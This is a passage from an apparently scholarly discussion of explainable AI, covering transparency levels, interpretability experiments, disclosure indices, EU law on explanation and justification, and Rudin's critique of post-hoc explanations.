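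Both weights describe the records correctly. Each gives the difference in risk between vaccinated and unvaccinated people who are alike in the model's other features, so its meaning depends on which features those are. An explanation of one weight therefore has to mention the rest of the model, even though the definition of decomposability suggests that a model can be explained part by part. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues pass on a related warning that the weights in logistic regression partly reflect unrecorded differences between people, so comparing them across models with different variables, or across groups and periods, is risky.

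### Two meanings of algorithmic transparency

Lipton's third level concerns training. Suppose an algorithm has to find the weight w in the model y = wx from two past cases, one with x = 1 and outcome 2, the other with x = 2 and outcome 3. The usual measure of error adds the squares of the misses:

E(w) = (2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13

The graph of this function is called the error surface. Here it is a single bowl with its lowest point at w = 1.6, and an algorithm that moves downhill in small steps will get there from any starting point.

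In a network with two layers of one unit each, the product of two weights, u and v, takes the place of w. Infinitely many pairs of weights then give the lowest error, including u = 1 and v = 1.6, and u = 2 and v = 0.8. The error surface is level at u = v = 0, so an algorithm that starts there never moves, and the error stays at 13 instead of falling to the lowest possible value of 0.2.

Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, provided that no feature duplicates another, as yearly and monthly income would. This is useful to a bank that retrains its model automatically because it rules out one way the new model could go wrong, although it does not show that the new data are good. Deep networks are far larger, and Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the heuristic procedures used to train them worked, or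 could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency differently, as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output. Their main condition is that people can explore the model fully through mathematical analysis. They still use the error surface as their example, however, and argue that because people can understand the error surface of a linear model, they can understand how the model will act in every situation.

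Each point on an error surface represents a possible setting of the parameters, and the trained model is only one of those points. The surface's bowl shape explains how the algorithm arrived at w = 1.6, but finding the model's prediction for x = 10 requires the formula y = 1.6x. That formula would be just as clear if somebody had guessed the number.

The two meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a committee at the bank had written the loan formula by hand, Lipton's definition would not apply because there would be no training algorithm, but the formula would be fully open to mathematical analysis. An author who calls a model algorithmically transparent therefore needs to specify whether this refers to training or prediction.

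### Whether the levels are nested

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim that the three levels are nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, some very small models are counterexamples.

The score 2x₁₇ + x₄₀ is simulatable because a person can calculate it in their head, but if nobody knows what the features stand for, its parts have no meaning and it is not decomposable.

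A small neural network can also reproduce the loan score. It has one hidden unit, h, between its inputs and its output:

h = max(0, A + B − 1)

score = 2A + B + 2h

The hidden unit h equals 1 for an applicant with both a steady income and a clean record, and 0 for everyone else, so the network again returns 0, 1, 2 and 5. The model is simulatable because anyone can work through it. However, it lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because the standard training method is not guaranteed to find these weights. If the starting weights make the sum inside the brackets negative for all four kinds of applicant, h is zero for all of them, and small changes to its weights alter none of the scores. The training algorithm then has no basis for adjusting those weights, and the network never learns the interaction.

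Decomposability does not guarantee algorithmic transparency either. If a developer finds a list of rules by random search, each rule may be clear even though nobody can prove that another search would find the same list or one as good.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can partly defend the claim that the levels nest. They describe a simulatable model as a decomposable one that is also self-contained enough for a person to think about as a whole. Their version of algorithmic transparency also admits the small network, since mathematical analysis can cover all four cases. The levels therefore nest by definition, but this leaves them with no name for what is special about 2x₁₇ + x₄₀, which people can calculate without understanding it. It is safer to check a real model for each property separately.

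### When transparent families lose a level

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply the levels to common families of models. They regard six families as transparent, but note that as a model grows, it may lose simulatability and then decomposability, until only mathematical analysis can reveal how it behaves.

| Family | How it predicts | Loses simulatability when | Loses decomposability when |
|---|---|---|---|
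| Linear and logistic regression | Adds weighted features | There are too many features and interactions | Features and interactions need mathematical tools to analyse |
| Decision trees | Asks a sequence of questions | The tree is too large to work through | The tree grows further and its questions combine features in complex ways |
| K-nearest neighbours | Takes a vote among similar past cases | There are too many variables or neighbours, or similarity is complicated | Nobody can break the measure of similarity into parts |
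| Rule-based learners | Applies if-then rules | People must split the rules into chunks to analyse them | The rules themselves are too complicated |
| Generalised additive models | Adds a curve for each feature | The curves and interactions exceed what people can follow | The model needs mathematical tools to analyse |
| Bayesian models | Combines conditional probabilities | The relationships involve too many variables | Relationships stay obscure even one at a time |

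The transparency of k-nearest neighbours depends on K and on how similarity is measured. With K = 3, a clerk can compare a new application with the three most similar past ones and see how they turned out. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues liken this to the way people decide from experience, and note that users can change K and see how the prediction changes. With K = 500, there are too many past applications for anyone to review. If the similarity measure simply adds the difference in age to the difference in yearly income, a gap of $1,000 counts for more than any possible gap in age, and the "similar" applicants are just people with similar incomes.

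Rule-based learners become harder to understand as they gain more rules, which cover more cases, or longer rules, which are more specific. Developers sometimes use fuzzy rules, which contain imprecise terms such as "high income", because they can cover a wider range with fewer rules.

A generalised additive model lets the user read each feature's contribution from its own graph. Showing an interaction between two features requires a surface instead of a curve, and nobody can draw an interaction among five. In Bayesian networks, which can link diseases to symptoms, the number of probabilities grows even faster. A symptom with two possible causes, each present or absent, needs four probabilities, whereas one with ten may need 1,024.

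The survey classifies tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks as meeting none of the three levels of transparency, and prescribes post-hoc explanation for them. This is too strict for whole families of models. The network with one hidden unit fits on two lines, and an ensemble of two trees with three questions each is easy to work through. A support vector machine separates categories with a boundary that depends only on the cases closest to it, and a linear one computes a weighted sum of features, just as linear regression does. The table is a fair guide to models of the size people normally use, but one still has to look at the individual model.

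The survey is also too generous to the transparent families in marking post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for all six in its table. In the text, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated outcomes correctly in only 10% of cases when given statistical results as probabilities, but in 46% when given them as natural frequencies, such as "8 out of 100 people". How a transparent model's results are presented evidently makes a large difference.

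### What people do with a transparent model

Simulatability is defined by what a person can do, so researchers can test it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

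The researchers varied only how they presented the model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square feet) or eight, and people either saw its weights or received only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess and p the participant's own estimate of the price, then |m − g| measures how badly the participant simulates the model, and |m − p| measures how far the participant's estimate is from the model's prediction.

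People who saw the weights of the two-feature model simulated it best, as the researchers had expected (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). A later analysis showed that people who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw none. This result fits poorly with Lipton's definition, which counts the eight-feature model as simulatable because a person can do eight multiplications and add the results by hand. Participants who received a flat $2.50 for the whole task presumably didn't do this arithmetic.

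Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5). Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The final apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The other three experiments were designed to find out why.

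| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | People corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | People corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

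The third experiment also measured how much people follow a model by their weight of advice. This is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes her estimate to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again the researchers found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference.

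Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload keeps people who are busy with the weights from noticing that an apartment is odd. The fourth experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a message that tells everyone what to look for could remove a difference between the groups whatever had caused it.

The researchers themselves benefited from transparency, because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. Visible weights may thus help an analyst who examines a model in advance more than a user who judges cases one at a time. The experiments tested laypeople on one kind of model, so experienced loan officers or doctors might behave differently.

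The second experiment closely replicated the first, but the same team ran both. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) provides a partial comparison by another team. In that study, people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two black-box models. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect on their success (estimate 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06). This result does not contradict the apartment study, since the task was different, but it suggests that a short list of features can help people predict a model's output without helping them judge the model's quality.

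### Transparency as disclosure

The researchers chose what all these participants saw. Outside the laboratory, the organisation that owns a model decides what other people may see. It can disclose information about the data and computing power used to build the model, the model itself, and how people use it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on such disclosures. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twelve of these concern data acquisition, including the main sources of each type of data and the instructions given to the people who produced it. This was the index's third edition, which Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated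 as current in October 2026.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which matters because a model may do well on a test that was in its training data.

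The drop from 58 overstates the decline because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and covered a different set of companies. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Openness in one respect does not guarantee it in others. Developers of open models, which outsiders can download, scored higher on average than other companies, but Wan and colleagues found a wide split among them, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30. Anyone who downloads a large open model has all its parameters but may not know what data it was trained on. Full disclosure also does not make a model comprehensible, even if the model is only a tree. At 50 nodes to a page, the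 tree of depth 20 would fill about 21,000 pages.

Many developers do not release the parameters. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises another Stanford report, developers in 2025 most often released models through an interface that lets customers use a model without getting a copy of it. Developers rarely shared their training code.

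A comprehensible model can also be secret, sometimes for a defensible reason. A bank that published its loan formula would show applicants which features to change. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. The credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and suggest guides to improving them. Simpler formulas are easier to exploit, so a bank may have more reason to hide an understandable model than an obscure one.

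Disclosure can supply information that no inspection of a model would reveal, such as the care that the asthma patients in the pneumonia records received. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act require a more basic kind of disclosure. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* divides these duties between providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them.

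| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated or manipulated content so that machines can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
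| Disclose deepfakes and generated text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) adds that the duty to disclose generated text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to comply with the marking and labelling rules. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*.

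None of the four duties requires anyone to explain how a model works. A chatbot's provider can satisfy the first with a one-line notice. The Act goes further for providers of general-purpose models, who have had to meet transparency and documentation requirements since August 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the provisions for enforcing those requirements took effect on 2 August 2026. A notice that the bank used AI doesn't tell an applicant why she got a low score, so she has to rely on other rules about explaining decisions.

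## Justification

An applicant with a low loan score may want to know how the bank arrived at it, or why she should accept it as right. Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and Justification in Machine Learning*, treat these as separate requests. According to Miller, they use "justification" to mean an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was made. Ordinary English does not make this distinction. Preece gives the common definition of an explanation as "a reason or justification given for an action or belief".

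The loan score f = 2A + B + 2AB illustrates the difference between explaining a score and justifying it. A clerk explains a score of 5 by working through the formula. A loan officer justifies it by pointing out that people with a steady income and a clean record usually repay. That would be just as good a reason to lend if the bank had picked the score at random. The clerk's explanation doesn't depend on repayment rates, so it would still be true if people with clean records usually defaulted.

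### Rules without reasons

Researchers met this problem in expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised physicians on antibiotics. To see why MYCIN requested a piece of information, a physician could display the rule it was applying.

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by a simple rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under seven. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he understood all the words but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline can permanently stain developing teeth. MYCIN had no record of this because the program could withhold the drug from children without this information.

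Clancey analysed MYCIN's rules in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), and used "support" for the causal and social context that justifies a rule but is missing from it. For the rule against giving tetracycline to young children, the causal part is that the drug stains developing teeth, and the social part is that people dislike stained teeth. A physician who knows both, and not only the rule, can judge when to break it, for example if a child has a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat.

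In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, and some did not understand its questions. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

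The program could not have given that answer because it produced explanations by translating its own code into English. It could accurately report that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium matters. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers knew the medical reasons when they wrote the code, but the code could run without them.

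Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the advisory program and record its reasoning. His system, XPLAIN, started from the general goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It then looked up a principle that served this goal: if a condition makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, check for the condition and give less of the drug when it is present. XPLAIN searched a store of medical facts for conditions that fit and found two, high calcium and low potassium. Like digitalis, each makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set the pace, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. XPLAIN therefore wrote a check for each condition and saved the facts behind it. A physician who typed "why?" when the program asked about potassium was shown the facts behind that check.

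XPLAIN's justifications also explained the program, because the program had been derived from the facts they cited. But the developer had to supply any numerical constants, so the record of the derivation could show why the dose should go down but not why it should go down by a quarter. A trained machine learning model has no such derivation to record, because nobody infers its weights from medical facts.

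By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that a rule has a single objective justification. He thought people could rationalise a rule, or argue against it, in any number of ways as circumstances change. For instance, if chemists developed a tetracycline that did not harm teeth, MYCIN's tetracycline rule would lose its justification even though the program had not changed. Clancey preferred to record a "design rationale", which explains what was wrong with the previous version of the rules and so helps the people who will revise them.

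### Causes and supporting reasons

Philosophers draw a similar distinction in the study of human action. A motivating reason moves a person to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anybody. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates this with the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

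A model has no motives, so the closest equivalent to a motivating reason is the calculation that produced the output. Babic and colleagues argue that methods for explaining a black box after training are supposed to give this kind of reason but usually fail, because they describe a simpler approximation of the model. They want institutions to give normative reasons instead. They draw on the example of American appeal courts, which generally examine the reasons a trial judge has stated and do not try to discover what really moved the judge.

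They make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, and it matters more than they acknowledge. Stated reasons are usually enough because appeal courts can assume that the trial judge at least considered the case. They can no longer assume this when there is evidence of a bribe. Someone who relies on an opaque model has much weaker grounds for a similar assumption, since the model may have responded to something that no judge would consider.

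The paper's main example raises the same difficulty. An algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. The first 50 places go to patients who are white, over 50 years old and in poor health, and the last 50 to patients who are black, aged between 21 and 30 and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. But if a lottery produced it, they note, one could argue that the procedure was fair whatever the result. They would not normally favour a lottery for kidneys, though they think it might be acceptable for urgently needed vaccines. The patients can assess this defence only if they know whether there was a lottery. A justification that appeals to the process therefore needs a true explanation of the process.

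### Faithful, plausible and justified

The pneumonia model shows that a true explanation of a prediction may not justify it. A patient's asthma correctly explains the model's low estimate of risk, but asthma patients had a low death rate in the records because they received intensive care. In an invented example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 11% of other patients die with ordinary care, and 20% of the asthma patients would have died with ordinary care. The hospital's records would contain the first two rates but not the third, so a model trained on them could rate asthma patients as lower risk even though they would be at higher risk with ordinary care.

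Whether the model's output is justified depends on what people use it for. "Low risk" is a correct forecast for patients who will receive the usual treatment, but a dangerously wrong reason to send an asthmatic patient home. Transparency does not prevent this kind of failure. Babic and colleagues imagine an organ allocation rule that is simple, public and fair except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Such a rule would be indefensible even though everybody could understand it.

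A sound justification can also fail to describe how the model reached its output. Suppose a model labels a prostate tissue sample as high-grade cancer. A pathologist sees cribriform glands on the slide, which indicate a high grade, and writes a sound justification for the diagnosis. The model, however, had responded to an artefact at the edge of the slide. The diagnosis is right and the evidence supports it, but the pathologist's reasons don't help predict what the model will do with the next slide.

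Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the standard terms for part of this problem. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. The pathologist's account of the glands is highly plausible but unfaithful to the model. A plausible explanation does not necessarily justify an output, because people can be convinced by bad reasons. A loan officer might accept that an applicant is a poor risk because of her neighbourhood, even where the law forbids the bank to consider where she lives.

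| Property | What one compares | How it can fail in the pathology example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation with the model's actual calculation | The report cites the glands, but the model responded to the edge of the slide |
| Plausibility | The explanation with what its audience finds convincing | The report describes the calculation accurately in terms that the pathologist finds absurd |
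| Justification | The output with the evidence and the relevant standards | The report gives the artefact as the ground for the diagnosis |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for medical images. An explanation has "causal validity" if the features it highlights influence the prediction, which researchers can test by covering those features and running the model again. It has "causability" if it helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding of the causes. Innani and colleagues think clinical trust requires both. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worrying because it gives people confidence in a model that only happened to be right. Written reasons from a language model carry the same risk, since they may support an answer that the model reached in another way.

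### An experiment with share prices

Biran also tested whether justifications help people make decisions. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), he and Kathleen McKeown argue that explaining a rule-based system was often enough to let users judge its conclusions, but that explaining a modern model justifies its output only to experts. They therefore describe the evidence for a prediction instead of how the model works. Their view of rule-based systems is generous, given what Clancey and Swartout found.

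Their method compares two quantities for each feature of a linear model. The effect is the feature's weight multiplied by its value in the current case. The importance is the weight multiplied by the feature's average value among training cases in the predicted category. Suppose a loan model gives two points for a steady income, and 90% of approved applicants in the training data have one. The importance of income for approval is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the model approves somebody without a steady income, the effect is 0, and the method labels income "missing evidence". A reader might conclude that the approval is a mistake, or that the rest of the application is unusually strong. Other combinations of effect and importance get labels such as normal evidence, exceptional evidence and counter-evidence. A program turns the labels into sentences and adds definitions of the features from Wikipedia.

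For the experiment, Biran and McKeown trained a logistic regression model on two years of prices to predict whether shares in large American companies would rise or fall over ten business days. The model used 23 features and was right 58.5% of the time for predictions made the day after the training period. They then showed its 7 July 2016 predictions for 487 unnamed companies to 33 online workers with no special experience of investment or machine learning. Each worker saw the prediction alone, with a chart of the main features' effects, with the generated text, or with both, and decided whether to buy the share or avoid it. The workers answered 1,948 questions in all, and the two who made the most virtual money received bonuses.

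| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Share of purchases that rose | 56.6% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Share of rising stocks that people bought | 15.5% | 23.3% | 22.7% | 26.6% |
| Financial return | 1.71% | 2.10% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Agreement with the model | 85.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Said the information helped | 45.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
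| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Every kind of justification improved accuracy significantly compared with the prediction alone. Text and chart together beat the chart alone, but Biran and McKeown found no significant difference between text alone and chart alone. People given a justification also agreed with the model slightly less often, which Biran and McKeown take as a sign that these people had enough information to notice some of the model's errors.

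The accuracy figures deserve a closer look, because even the best group did worse than a coin toss. Let r be the share of stocks that rose. With the prediction only, people bought 15.5% of the rising stocks, and 56.6% of their purchases rose, so they bought 0.155r that rose and 0.119r that did not. Their correct decisions were the rising stocks they bought and the others they avoided:

0.155r + (1 − r − 0.119r) = 0.239

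This gives r = 0.79, and the other three columns of the table give the same value. About 79% of the stocks rose, so anyone who bought all of them would have been right 79% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, people bought about 22% of the stocks when they saw only the prediction and about 31% when they saw text and chart. Even random extra purchases would have raised the share of purchases that gained value to about 65%, because about 85% of the stocks people had not already bought went up. The actual share was 68%, but with only about 150 purchases in that group, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that justifications made people more satisfied and more willing to buy, but it is weak evidence that justifications helped them tell good predictions from bad ones.

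### Whether reliability is enough

One could also try to justify reliance on the model as a whole rather than its single outputs. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023) starts by asking whether models' being hard to interpret is a problem at all. Some philosophers answer that it need not be if the model is reliable.

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this position for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* and call it computational reliabilism. It builds on the older philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, for example, although few of them could explain how vision works. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a computational process is reliable: formal checks and comparisons with real data, tests of whether its results survive changes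 in its assumptions, its record of past successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied the idea to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*

Medicine already relies to some extent on evidence that a treatment works, without a full explanation of how. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and because they trust drug regulators. Similarly, Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, and explainability as recommended.

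Average accuracy, however, can hide much lower accuracy for a minority. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients. If 900 of the patients belong to a majority for whom it is right 98% of the time, it correctly diagnoses 882 of them but only 68 of the other 100. The 95% average should give a patient in the minority little reassurance. A reliabilist can reply that developers should measure reliability for each group separately. This is good advice, but patients belong to countless groups, and somebody has to decide which ones to test.

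The pneumonia model poses a harder problem because it would have passed the usual test. The test records came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients also received intensive care, so its predictions for them would have been accurate. The model becomes unreliable only when a hospital changes treatment based on its predictions. Reliabilists can answer that expert knowledge is one of their four sources of evidence, and that a doctor would have objected to the pattern. But the doctor could object only after somebody had found out what the model had learned, so in this case the explanation was part of the evidence about reliability. A clinical trial of the model could also have exposed the error, but only by harming some of the patients.

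Some decisions have no correct answer to measure reliability against. A prediction of how long a transplanted kidney will last can be checked against what happens, but no later event shows whether a patient deserved a higher place in the queue, since that depends on how one weighs need against likely benefit. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this objection. They hold that reliability justifies believing a medical algorithm's results, but that a physician needs more than justified belief to act on them. Babic and colleagues likewise say that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is both reliable and justifiable.

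The case for reliability alone is strongest when many outcomes become known quickly and acting on the predictions does not change those outcomes. Machines that sort letters by postal code meet these conditions, but hospital triage does not.

### Justifiability and contestability

Henin and Le Métayer (2022), in *Beyond Explainability*, distinguish an explanation, which describes the system and depends only on it, from a justification, which is meant to show that a decision complies with a norm outside the system. They pair justification with contestation, which is meant to show that a decision is bad by the same kind of norm. For example, a bank that denies someone a loan might justify the decision by citing its policy of lending only to people whose predicted risk of default is below 5%. The applicant could dispute the prediction, or accept it and object that the policy breaks a law against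 discrimination.

Innani and colleagues use the terms "justifiability" and "contestability" for pathology, and apply the first to the decision to use a model as well as to its outputs. A hospital defends a system for grading prostate cancer by showing that it works in the laboratory and the clinic, that its stated probabilities are accurate, that it treats groups of patients fairly, and that it fits the accepted standard of care. A system can meet all these conditions and still give a particular patient the wrong grade. Contestability addresses such errors. Innani and colleagues define it as the ability of pathologists and patients to inspect, challenge, override or appeal against an output. In their example, a pathologist overrides the suggested grade and records the disagreement in the report, which triggers a review.

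Babic and colleagues defend the demand for justifications on practical grounds. Justifications limit power, because an official who has to state a criterion gives other people something to criticise. Suppose a hospital says that it treats the sickest flu patients first, but turns out to refuse black patients four times as often as white ones. The justification stands if the white patients really were sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in black patients. People can check this only because the hospital stated its criterion.

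Babic and colleagues do not think every output needs a justification. Financial trading algorithms make too many decisions for that, while people refused a scarce medical treatment have a strong claim to one. For cases between these extremes, they suggest giving justifications on request. They want humans to write the justifications because they would not leave the choice between moral principles to a machine. This makes justifications labor-intensive, and they acknowledge the danger that an institution may offer a perfunctory one merely to placate people and suppress criticism.

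### Which of the two the law requires

Lawyers have long treated giving reasons as a protection for the people a decision affects. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, in *Lost in Translation*, write that it supports due process and acknowledges those people as agents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a version of this protection. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has consented, but she can then demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, so for years lawyers disagreed about whether the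 regulation created a right to one.

The agency that calculates a credit score is often not the company that turns the customer away, so it was unclear whether scoring was itself an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that it is if the other company "draws strongly" on the score.

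The CJEU addressed the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had led to her rejection.

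The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not meet this obligation by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan score, the bank could tell an applicant with a steady income and a missed payment that she scored 2 and would have scored 5 without the missed payment. A company can obtain such statements for a black-box model by changing the inputs and running the model again.

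Companies cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their personal data where access would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

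The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the procedure the company used. It must also be intelligible, but a clear and convincing account of a different procedure would not comply. The ruling does not require the company to show that its criteria were good. If Dun & Bradstreet had marked people down for their address, saying so plainly could meet the duty to explain, however poor the reason. According to the CJEU's announcement of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the purpose of the explanation is to let the person understand and challenge the decision. It is then up to the customer to dispute whether the decision was justified.

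Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. It covers decisions taken by a person as well as fully automated ones. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Those elements may include an official's own grounds, which brings Article 86 closer to a statement of reasons. However, it does not require the reasons to be good, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

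Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation. The Austrian case is a reason to want both. If the woman had only had a right to a justification, the phone operator could have defended its refusal with any acceptable reason for doubting a customer's credit, and she would not have learned whether that reason had affected her score.

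## Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Most taxonomies of explainable AI begin by separating models that people can understand without further explanation from models that need a post-hoc explanation. For example, a bank might use a scoring formula short enough to read, or it might train whatever model predicts best and then use a method such as LIME or SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to a score.

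The division follows Lipton's two questions, how a model works and what else people can learn from it. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past patients can be useful even if she learns nothing about its calculations. Lipton warns that the division is "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to reveal what a model's parameters do, which is part of how it works. The four test applications that reveal the bank's whole loan formula are also a post-hoc method, and they make the model completely transparent.

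### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on post-hoc explanations when a decision deeply affects someone's life. She claims that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, that these errors are unacceptable when the stakes are high, and that interpretable models are often just as accurate. If all three claims hold, a court or hospital usually gains nothing by choosing a black box.

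Rudin is referring to explanations that are simpler models imitating the black box. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. So if people still need it, the simpler model must get some cases wrong. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, Rudin reasons, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and people cannot trust any of them.

That last step overlooks that anyone who can run both models on an applicant can see whether they agree about her, and can discard the explanation if they don't. But comparing outputs cannot show whether the models agree for the same reasons. Suppose a court's score is 1 for anyone with a prior arrest and 0 for everyone else. In the records, members of one group have either no arrests or two, and members of a second group all have exactly one. A formula that gives half a point per arrest, plus half a point for belonging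 to the second group, reproduces every score in the records, even though the court's rule ignores group membership.

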